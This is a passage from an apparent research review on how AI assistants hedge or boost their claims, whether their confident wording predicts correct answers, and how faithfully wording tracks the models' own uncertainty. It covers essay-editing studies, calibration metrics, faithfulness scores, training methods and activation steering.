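Editing allows a closer comparison, because the person's draft and the model's edit make the same argument. In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had four models polish 106 essays by university students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, whose English was upper-intermediate. The essays argued about part-time jobs or a smoking ban. A script counted hedges such as "may" and "perhaps" and boosters such as "must" and "undoubtedly". The table gives the average rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

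| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 7.97 (8.62) | 9.26 (7.26) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 3.98 (3.75) | 4.91 (4.31) |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 6.50 (6.35) | 7.36 (6.80) |
| GPT-4o | 7.88 (5.83) | 7.21 (5.12) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 8.68 (7.09) | 8.59 (7.08) |

Boosters fell in every model's version. Hedges halved with Gemini, barely changed with GPT-4o and rose slightly with DeepSeek.

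Hedging rates vary so much between essays that the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages or larger. At the students' average rate, a 250-word essay contains two hedges, and one more "may" would raise its rate by 4 per 1,000 words. Given this variation, only Gemini's fall in hedges is clearly larger than chance would explain. If we treat the versions as separate samples, that fall is more than four standard errors, while DeepSeek's rise is less than one. A test that compared each essay with its own revision might detect smaller changes.

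Gemini removed hedges and boosters in almost equal proportions, which left more plain statements. Readers tend to treat plain statements almost like boosted ones, so its essays may sound firmer than the originals despite having fewer boosters.

The averages can also hide changes in individual sentences. One student wrote "I feel it is not advisable" about students working part-time, and Qwen changed the phrase to "I do not generally advise". Liu and Zhu see the revision as more authoritative. It would count as more hedged under the Hyland list from the persuasion experiment, which contains "generally" but not "feel".

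In another essay, a student introduced personal opinions about smoking in restaurants with "in my opinion" and "I think". GPT-4o's version calls secondhand smoke "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard", which replaces one writer's view with a claim of general agreement. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar shift. Models removed the first-person voice when they edited essays, and people who relied heavily on a model cited expert opinion and statistics more often than people who wrote without one. A study that counts only hedges would record the loss of "I think" but miss an evidential, such as "experts agree", that replaced it.

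Liu and Zhu's prompt may also have influenced the results. They asked for text that met the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", and they recommend that future studies also try a neutral prompt. All four models are old by late 2026, and the newest, DeepSeek v3.2, left the most hedges in the text.

### Has the early pattern held?

The idea that AI text contains few hedges goes back to the first months of ChatGPT. Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, collected 90 essays from a forum where students ask for feedback on their English. They had ChatGPT write about the same topics with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and counted epistemic markers such as "I think", "it is believed" and "in my opinion". The average was 0.06 for the students, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and 0.00 for GPT-4. These differences are large compared with the variation between essays,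 but the students were not native speakers, so part of the gap may reflect how learners write English essays.

The same study reports lower figures for modals, at 10.84 for the students, 8.97 for GPT-3.5 and 6.12 for GPT-4. This category is less useful for measuring doubt, because it includes "definitely" as well as "potentially". The students' essays averaged 339 words and the models' about 250. The table gives no unit, but the figures look like counts per essay. If so, GPT-3.5 used more modals per 1,000 words than the students (36 against 32), and GPT-4 used fewer (24).

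Later research has done little to confirm the result for epistemic markers. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies but cites only the 2023 essay study for this finding. It also reports that "would", "might" and "could" appear less often in AI text than in human text, while "can" appears more often. "But", "although" and "however" are also less common in AI text, so counting those words as hedges would exaggerate the gap. Of the 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5, 40 looked at English, and only nine tried more than one prompt.

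One study in the survey suggests that models differ too much for a single answer. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) says that Reinhart and colleagues gave six models the first 500 words of human texts, asked for the next 500, and measured 66 features of grammar and style. Terčon and Dobrovoljc report that GPT-4o and its smaller version used downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", very often, while versions of Llama 3 avoided them. Most downtoners are approximators, which change the content of a claim, so this result doesn't show how often these models expressed doubt, but it does show that a finding about one model family can be wrong for another.

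In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by newer models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with 75 by experts and 75 by non-experts. The human texts came from magazines and websites and predate ChatGPT. Bakhshi distinguishes markers that ground a claim in evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without making clear what is in doubt. A remark that an issue is complex would be an example. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' texts as in the human ones.

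The prompt probably explains some of this, because it told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The magazine writers had no such instructions. Many of these remarks are also about a whole topic, so they are closer to disclaimers than to hedges on a particular claim. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that the 2023 pattern applies to current models.

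### Published research papers

Many scientists now use assistants to draft and revise papers, so if assistants generally stripped hedges out of text, research papers might contain fewer of them. Kosch and colleagues found no such fall in papers from the CHI conference, where the median rate was 98 hedges per 10,000 words in 1982, 96 in 2023 and 100 in 2026. They cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of modification by a language model by late 2024. If the tools had halved the hedges in a fifth of CHI papers, the average rate would have fallen by about a tenth.

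Boosters did rise, from 42.5 per 10,000 words in 2021–2023 to 49.4 in 2024–2026, a larger shift than between any earlier pair of consecutive three-year periods. In the student essays, by contrast, every model reduced the number of boosters.

Nobody knows which CHI papers involved an assistant, and authors can restore hedges that a model removed. The conference also grew quickly in these years and published more research on AI, which may have changed its typical wording regardless of assistant use. The CHI figures are therefore weak evidence about any particular model, but they count against a large, general loss of hedges in AI-assisted science.

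### Choosing a human baseline

Human hedging rates vary across these studies at least as much as they differ from model rates. The project managers used about 25 hedges per 1,000 words, CHI authors about 10 and the Chinese students about 8, though these figures are only roughly comparable because the word lists differ. Whether Llama hedges less than people therefore depends on the comparison group. Its rate in the meeting study, 12 hedges per 1,000 words, is about half the managers' rate and slightly above that of the CHI authors.

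Suppose a gardener asks why the leaves on her tomato plants are curling. These invented replies could all be reasonable:

- **Forum answer:** "Probably too much water? Mine did that last year."
- **Expert's letter:** "Your photographs suggest herbicide damage, although I can't rule out a virus without a sample."
- **Encyclopedia entry:** "Causes of leaf curl in tomatoes include heat, overwatering, herbicides and viruses."

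The forum user is guessing from one experience. The expert has examined evidence and explains what it cannot settle. The encyclopedia needs no hedge because it lists possible causes without diagnosing anyone's plant. An assistant that receives only the gardener's question knows as little about her plants as the forum user does, but it may answer in the style of an encyclopedia. If it writes "Your plants have had too much water", it is diagnosing her plants in the unhedged style that the encyclopedia uses only to list possible causes.

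A fair comparison would give people and models the same question, information and purpose, and ask for answers of similar length. In the meeting study, Llama and the managers followed the same preceding conversation, but the managers had sat through the whole meeting while Llama was given at most 180 words of it. Llama hedged less than the managers, even though having less information was a reason to hedge more. The persuasion experiment matched the purpose well, but not the length of the answers. None of these comparisons uses logs of ordinary conversations in which people ask an assistant for information.

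The comparison also depends on the form of the answer. Assistants include an epistemic marker in only about 5% of unprompted quiz answers, but a person asked for the capital of Tanzania in a written quiz would usually leave out the marker too and just write "Dodoma".

Researchers also need to know how much human texts vary among themselves. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) proposes a measure that takes this into account:

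stylistic shift = average difference between model and human passages / standard error of the difference between two consecutive human passages

A large value means the model differs from human writing by more than the normal variation in human texts would explain. The benchmark applies this to broad dimensions of style, but the same calculation would work for hedges. It would be especially useful for short texts like the student essays, where one or two words can change the hedging rate a lot.

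The right baseline also depends on what the assistant is replacing. If someone used to ask strangers on a forum, the relevant comparison is with forum answers, including bad guesses. If a patient would otherwise have received a specialist's letter, the comparison is with letters from specialists who had seen the same test results. An encyclopedia is a suitable baseline for general questions, such as what causes leaf curl, but not for diagnosing one gardener's tomatoes.

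## Whether a confident tone goes with a correct answer

A reader deciding which answers to check depends on linguistic calibration, which is how well the confidence of an assistant's wording matches the accuracy of its answers. An assistant could hedge as often as people do and still be poorly calibrated, by hedging correct answers and stating incorrect ones confidently. Most tests find that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, but that most wrong answers have no hedge.

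### Two error rates

People who say that an assistant is "confidently wrong" may have either of two figures in mind:

- P(wrong | confident), the share of confident answers that are wrong
- P(confident | wrong), the share of wrong answers that sound confident

Suppose an assistant states everything without hedging and is right 99 times out of 100. All of its wrong answers sound confident, but only 1% of its confident answers are wrong. Now suppose another assistant gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong. It writes "definitely" in ten answers, nine of which are wrong. The word is a strong sign of error, since 90% of the answers containing it are wrong, but those answers make up only 3% of the assistant's errors.

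The two rates are linked by how often the assistant sounds confident and how often it is wrong:

P(confident | wrong) = P(wrong | confident) × P(confident) / P(wrong)

Both rates depend on whether a study counts plain statements as confident or only answers with boosters.

### Quiz answers from 2023

Zhou and colleagues measured both rates for answers with boosters. Between June and November 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and the others added a request for a level of certainty, step-by-step reasoning or both.

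According to this paper's text, about 5% of answers contained an epistemic marker when the prompt only posed the question. The paper's table gives 6% (with hedges in 2% of answers and boosters in 0%), but the difference between 5% and 6% is too small to matter. Prompts that asked for a level of certainty raised the share to 71%.

Across all the answers, those with boosters were right 53% of the time and those with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, boosters appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Boosters appeared in 17% of the wrong answers, and these figures imply that hedges appeared in roughly the same share.

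The gap between 53% and 32% may exaggerate how well any single model's markers matched its accuracy. Two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used hedges more often than boosters, while larger models tended to do the reverse. If the smaller models also made more mistakes, hedged answers would be wrong more often in the pooled data even if no model hedged more when it was wrong.

### Five open models in 2026

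The best current evidence comes from *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026), which did not ask models to express confidence. It tested five models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. The models received 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail removed. Two of the researchers scored each answer's correctness and coded its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or "qualified", a middle level that included plain statements.

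The models gave 88.9% of their right answers without a hedge, compared with 75.3% of their wrong answers. This difference remained in a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between models, so it does not arise merely because the less accurate models hedge more.

A reader can use these rates to estimate how likely a hedged answer is to be wrong. About 44% of the attempted answers were wrong, so 1,000 answers would include about 440 wrong ones and 560 right ones. Hedges would appear on about 109 of the wrong answers (24.7%) and 62 of the right ones (11.1%).

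| | Hedged | Unhedged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 109 | 331 | 440 |
| Right | 62 | 498 | 560 |
| Total | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |
| Share wrong | 64% | 40% | 44% |

Overall, 44% of the answers are wrong. The error rate rises to 64% among hedged answers but falls only to 40% among unhedged ones. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would look up 171, catch 109 errors and miss 331.

Sadi and colleagues also report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded less confidently than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that wording separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

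If we sort answers only into hedged and unhedged, the calculation runs as follows:

- The wrong answer is hedged and the right one isn't: 0.247 × 0.889 = 0.220
- Both are hedged or neither is: 0.247 × 0.111 + 0.753 × 0.889 = 0.697
- AUROC = 0.220 + 0.697 / 2 = 0.57

The published figure is slightly lower because it also uses the assertive level. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, and the lower figure implies that the share was even smaller among right answers.

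In about 70% of pairs the wording is tied, and these ties hold the score close to 0.5. With two levels of wording, the calculation reduces to

AUROC = 0.5 + (hedge rate on wrong answers − hedge rate on right answers) / 2

A model that hedged 10% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones would score 0.55, even though every hedge was a correct warning. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean that hedges are uninformative or that they are rare. In this study, hedges were informative, but three-quarters of the errors had none.

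### Questions with a missing detail

The incomplete questions test whether models change their wording when they have to guess. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which a model can answer only by guessing which chief the user means.

The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases. When they answered, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. The share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing context or stated which person or thing the model had assumed. Sadi and colleagues conclude that readers can't tell from the wording that an answer is a guess.

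Hedging did increase on right answers, however, from 8.2% to 16.4%. Working back from the published percentages gives a fuller comparison:

| Version of the question | Attempted answers with a hedge | Hedged answers that were wrong | Unhedged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14% | 64% | 35% |
| Detail removed | 22% | 64% | 49% |

The models hedged more when a detail was missing, and hedged answers were equally unreliable with or without it. Unhedged answers looked the same to the reader, but their error rate rose from about a third to about a half when the detail was missing.

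A request for clarification, such as "Which chief do you mean?", is an abstention, but it warns a user more clearly than "I think" does. If we count these replies as warnings, 48% of replies to incomplete questions contained either a hedge or an abstention. As a share of all prompts, unhedged wrong answers were slightly less common for incomplete questions (25%) than for complete ones (30%).

### How far these figures apply

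Every model was instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably reduced hedging, since hedges are easy to drop from a short answer. Longer conversations might contain more hedges.

The coding probably also inflates the main result, that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The "qualified" level includes both plain statements and answers with words such as "likely" and "generally", so "It's likely Dodoma" counts as unhedged, although most linguists would call "likely" a hedge.

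The two raters initially agreed only moderately on the wording, with a kappa of 0.498. They reread the definitions and rescored the wording, as their protocol allowed, and then agreed on all 359 answers that both had scored. Perfect agreement shows that they applied the same rule, but the rule could still have been a bad one. In the same study, for example, both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers later recoded 247 replies as abstentions.

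The 44% error rate also depends on the test. Half the prompts lacked a detail, some questions came from a collection designed to cause model errors, and 14 of the 142 referred to answer options that the models never saw. Error rates in ordinary use may be much lower, and hedged answers would then be wrong less often. Suppose a model hedged correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test but got only 10% of answers wrong. About 20% of its hedged answers and 9% of its unhedged ones would be wrong, although the AUROC would stay the same.

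### Closed models

The five models in that study are all open, but many people use closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, for which comparable tests are scarce. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging. In one part of the test, the models wrote 5,460 answers without seeing any options. Hedging did not predict which of these answers were wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level.

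The three closed models answered about 60% of the questions correctly overall, and more than 90% of those on how tissues produce contrast in a scan. No model reached 30% on how to operate scanners made by GE. With accuracy varying this much by topic, even a model that hedged based on topic alone could have scored well above 0.50.

A score of 0.50 doesn't show whether the hedges were misplaced or almost absent. Radau also removed one good reason to hedge by telling the models which scanner to assume for questions about GE equipment, because some replies had depended on the scanner. This cut such replies from 1.7% to 0.07%. The result covers one specialist subject, and both companies have released newer models since May 2026.

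*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (April 2026) gives a more favorable impression of closed models. It counted how many wrong answers to unanswerable questions explicitly mentioned the underlying problem. The rate was 69.7% for Claude and 60.4% for GPT, compared with 53.3% for DeepSeek, 47.4% for Mistral and 42.2% for Phi. These rates are far higher than the 5.7% of attempted answers in which the open models noted a missing detail or stated an assumption.

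The tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A model can point out a problem with a question and still give a number without hedging. The figures also cover only wrong answers. To judge whether such remarks help users find errors, we would need to know how often the same models raise a problem when the question is fine and their answer is right.

### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

A user might still learn from experience how to interpret an assistant's markers, even if the assistant uses them differently than a person would. If answers marked "fairly certain" turn out to be right 75% of the time, the phrase is useful, as long as that rate is about the same on other topics.

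Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven datasets covering general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law. The prompt told the models to include one epistemic marker in each answer. For each marker, the researchers calculated how often the answers containing it were right, then used that rate to predict the accuracy of new answers with the same marker.

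When the new questions came from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points. When they came from a different dataset, it rose to 17.7. The models also gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, with an error of 16.6 points. Markers were therefore better calibrated than numbers on the same dataset and slightly worse on a different one.

The ranking of markers by accuracy also changed from one dataset to another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.21, and even the most consistent model reached only 0.37. Small samples could explain some of this variation, because the analysis included markers that appeared only ten times. But the average was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers that appeared at least 100 times.

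The accuracy of answers containing a given marker rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76, so the same marker was much less reliable on harder datasets. A calibrated speaker who moves from easy questions to hard ones will say "I'm certain" less often, so the answers that still include it remain mostly right. These models apparently did not adjust their wording enough to keep their markers reliable.

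One criticism by Liu and colleagues seems unfair. They treat it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had any marker with an accuracy below 10%. But several datasets consist of yes-or-no questions, so answers that a model marks "I'm unsure" because it is guessing should still be right about half the time. An accuracy below 10% would mean that the model was choosing the wrong option almost every time.

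The more accurate models in the study had steadier markers, which suggests that newer models might do better. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar analysis on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the markers looked fairly stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13. However, they linked each marker to the model's intrinsic confidence, so their results don't directly show whether the markers predict correct answers.

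However, the analysis counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and this accounted for much of the stability. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one small Qwen model showed no drop. For most models, the difference between hedging and not hedging carries over to new subjects better than the differences among hedges do, so users probably can't learn much from whether an assistant writes "possibly" or "probably".

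### Informative hedges, unmarked errors

These results can be read as showing that hedges work, because a hedged answer is usually more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, or that they fail, because most errors occur in answers without hedges. These findings can both be true of the same set of answers, as they were for a system from October 2026.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a system for cases where a retrieved document may contradict what a model already knows. The model first writes down relevant facts from memory six times. A small, separately trained network then gives each fact a confidence score, based partly on how many of the six runs produced it. The score determines the hedge: "I am confident" for 0.8 or above, "I believe" for 0.5 to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" for below 0.5. Finally, the model writes an answer that reports the document's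 claim and its own knowledge separately, under instructions to match the hedges to the scores.

The table shows how often the part based on the model's own knowledge was right.

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
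| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls at each step from confident to unsure for both models. This shows that ordinary hedges can sort answers by reliability when the system has a good estimate of confidence. The scores came from a separate network, however, so the models might not hedge as well unaided.

Despite the instructions, Qwen left out these phrases in 67% of its answers and Llama in 29%. Those answers were right about as often as each model's answers overall, so readers could infer almost nothing about correctness from a missing phrase. Of Qwen's errors, about 73% had none of these phrases and only 14% had one of the two weaker hedges. Of Llama's errors, 41% had a weaker hedge, but another 31% came with "I am confident" or similar wording.

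The unfavorable reading matters more for someone relying on an assistant, because they can't take a plain statement as a sign that checking is unnecessary, even though in most of these tests they would be right to take a hedge as a reason to check. More frequent hedging would help only if the extra hedges fell mainly on wrong answers. If Qwen had added "I believe" to all 1,758 of its unmarked answers, it would have hedged every error among them, but also more than 1,000 correct answers.

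## Whether wording follows the model's own uncertainty

Three-quarters of the wrong answers in the November 2026 test of open models had no hedge. The wording of some may still have been faithful to the model's intrinsic confidence, which is high when a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers can test faithfulness, unlike calibration, without an answer key.

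### Faithful and wrong

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use a thought experiment to illustrate the difference between being calibrated and following the model's own uncertainty. A model trained on conspiracy channels absorbs some of their false claims and repeats them consistently. To be calibrated, it would have to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure" about these claims, which would suit the facts but misrepresent how certain the model is.

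They also argue that a model can hedge its errors selectively only if something inside it distinguishes them from its correct answers. If nothing does, and 60% of its answers are right, the calibrated policy is to put "probably" in front of every answer. Users would then know how reliable the model is overall, but not which answers to check.

Confidence scores partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put the usual AUROC on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a model with well-calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71 that answered 25% of questions wrongly. Declining the questions it was least sure of could cut its error rate to 5%, but this also lost 52% of its correct answers. They therefore recommend that models keep answering and word each answer according to their confidence.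 Models would still make confident errors, which the paper calls "honest mistakes" and which only better knowledge can fix.

If a model's wording follows its own uncertainty, "I'm confident" would mean only that the model would probably give the same answer again. Many users would assume it also means that the answer, such as a drug dose, is right.

### Estimating confidence from repeated answers

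In the 2024 study, Yona and colleagues estimated intrinsic confidence by asking each question again. After the model gave its answer, they sampled 20 more, and a second language model judged whether each one contradicted the first:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / sampled answers)

If the model first answers "1961" and eight of the twenty further answers give another year, its confidence in 1961 is 0.6. The method counts contradictions because different answers can be compatible, as "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are when given as someone's birthplace. On 100 examples, scores based on the judge's decisions correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

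The estimate measures only how much the answers vary. A model that has learned a false date and repeats it twenty times gets a confidence of 1.0, and more samples will not reveal the error.

### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues treat an answer as a set of *n* assertions. Each has a confidence and a decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would give the assertion judging only by the response. A judge model supplies the decisiveness scores. The faithfulness of the answer is

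faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

An invented answer about Tanzania shows the calculation:

| Assertion | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dodoma is the capital." | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "The government chose it in 1973." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Parliament possibly moved there in 1996." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The average gap is 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23, so the answer scores about 0.77. That score looks decent even though the model stated the second assertion as plain fact and contradicted it in 12 of 20 repeats. A gap of 0.6 also lowers the score by the same amount whether the wording was too firm or too hedged.

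### Correcting for models that are usually sure

If a model never hedges, every assertion has a decisiveness of 1. The gap between decisiveness and confidence is then 1 − confidence, so faithfulness equals confidence. Over a whole dataset, the model's score is its average confidence. A model with an average confidence of 0.95 would score 0.95 without ever adjusting its wording. A less certain model that hedges carefully, with an average gap of only 0.1, would score lower, at 0.9.

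To correct for this, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average across the bins. This gives the few answers on which a model is very unsure as much weight as the many on which it is sure. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95 in the highest, for an average of 0.5.

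Papers that use cMFG generally treat 0.5 as the score for any wording unrelated to confidence. This is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but the definition gives more moderate wording a higher score even if it is just as unrelated:

| Wording, whatever the model's confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain (decisiveness 1) | 0.50 |
| Certain or completely doubtful at random (1 or 0) | 0.50 |
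| Any level from 0 to 1, at random | 0.67 |
| Always fifty-fifty (0.5) | 0.75 |

If every answer has the same decisiveness *d*, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2, which is smallest at *d* = 0.5. Wording unrelated to confidence therefore can't score above about 0.75 if all ten bins contain answers, so a higher score shows that the two are linked. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 could come from such a link or from saying "maybe" in every answer, so studies should also report how strongly decisiveness and confidence correlate.

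Empty bins are also a problem, because many models are rarely unsure. The variant that Gani and colleagues use, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence a model displays and puts equal numbers of answers in each bin. But the baseline then depends on that range, so a model that never hedges would score about 0.8 if its confidence runs from 0.6 to 1.

### How models have scored

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on how well their wording matched their confidence. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. Decisiveness and confidence were still only weakly correlated, because the models hedged on some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge on some they gave inconsistently.

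*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics and science questions. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The study also tried four short prompts, such as an instruction to convey confidence "as a human would". With the best prompt for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best prompts after seeing the scores.

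Some of the low scores are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 on one dataset with no special prompt. If all ten bins had contained answers, even the least faithful wording possible would have scored more than 0.2, so some bins must have been empty. The 0.00 scores lower both models' averages.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions that described the model as highly aware of its own certainty and gave examples of hedges. These instructions raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no prompt and up to 0.24 over a basic request to hedge. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from the basic request 83% of the time.

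The researchers' own results suggest that the language about self-awareness, which they call crucial, plays a smaller role. They tested four models on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, many of them obscure. Instructions with the hedging examples but without the self-awareness language produced roughly half to three-quarters of the gain from the full instructions. With the full instructions, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.75, the same score as a model that sounds fifty-fifty about everything. The score alone can't show how much of its improvement came from better-placed hedges and how much from milder wording throughout.

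The study also applied three methods for matching confidence to accuracy. Two of them lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The researchers conclude that such methods can harm faithfulness, but many of these scores are again too low to have come from ten filled bins, so the size of the harm is in doubt.

For more recent models, the May 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues gives a typical range of 0.5 to 0.7, but doesn't name the models or include a table of results. The paper interprets this range as a weak link between wording and confidence. The scores alone don't establish even a weak link, because the whole range is below 0.75.

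All these scores are based on how a human reader would interpret hedges. A model might instead use hedges consistently but in its own way, such as regularly using "perhaps" when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan tested this by using each marker's average intrinsic confidence to predict the confidence of new sentences that contained it. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one, so the confidence associated with its markers changed with the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers all had similar average confidence, which makes prediction easy and the choice of marker uninformative.

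### Training models to hedge faithfully

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on hedged versions of their own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and estimated the confidence of each answer by comparing it with the other samples. They used a fixed table to convert these estimates into hedges. For example, confidence above 0.9 became "certain", 0.55 to 0.70 became "likely", 0.2 to 0.3 became "unlikely", and 0.1 or less became "impossible". Another language model then rewrote each answer to include its hedge. None of these steps required knowing the correct answers.

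| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Both OLMo models scored above 0.75 on new PopQA questions, which indiscriminate hedging could not achieve. The larger model scored nearly as well on two other question sets (0.76 and 0.77), and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. The judge scored decisiveness using the same table of hedges, which probably favored the trained models.

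Some of the trained model's answers name a candidate while suggesting that the candidate is wrong. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." More than half of the larger OLMo model's PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". If a model gives a different name each time it is asked, its confidence in any one name is low, so the formula rewards this wording. But "It is impossible that she directed it" is a strong negative claim that the model has no grounds for, and "I don't know" would be more accurate.

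*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. Yona and colleagues (2026) warn that training can teach a model a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. If the model's answers also vary most on rare subjects, a high cMFG would not show that it had learned this shortcut.

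### A direction for verbal uncertainty

Other researchers have looked for the source of hedging inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction in these activations that controls how uncertain an answer sounds. They collected questions that a model answered hesitantly and questions that it answered firmly. For each group, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer:

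direction = average for hesitant answers − average for firm answers

Adding a multiple of this difference while the model wrote made its answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. This worked in three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, although Qwen was less sensitive. A difference found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The uncertainty a model expressed in words was only loosely related to how much its answers varied in meaning between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions (real users' queries) and 0.05 on PopQA.

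Ji and colleagues used the direction to reduce this mismatch. When a detector flagged a likely error, they pushed the activations toward uncertainty, and pushed harder when the answers varied a lot but the wording was firm. Averaged over the three datasets, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses. Its correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

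Abstention accounts for more of this improvement than hedging. After the change, 25.7% of responses were still wrong answers, so only 3.4% were both wrong and hedged. Hedged answers were rare in the original outputs, where the models mostly either answered firmly or refused. The direction may therefore partly separate answering from refusing.

As a control, the researchers also pushed Llama's activations in random directions. On Natural Questions, this reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the uncertainty direction reduced them to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, random pushes had most of the same effect, reducing confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the uncertainty direction reduced them to 19.0%. Some of the benefit evidently came from disturbing the model in any direction when it was about to make a mistake.

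### Is it the model's own uncertainty?

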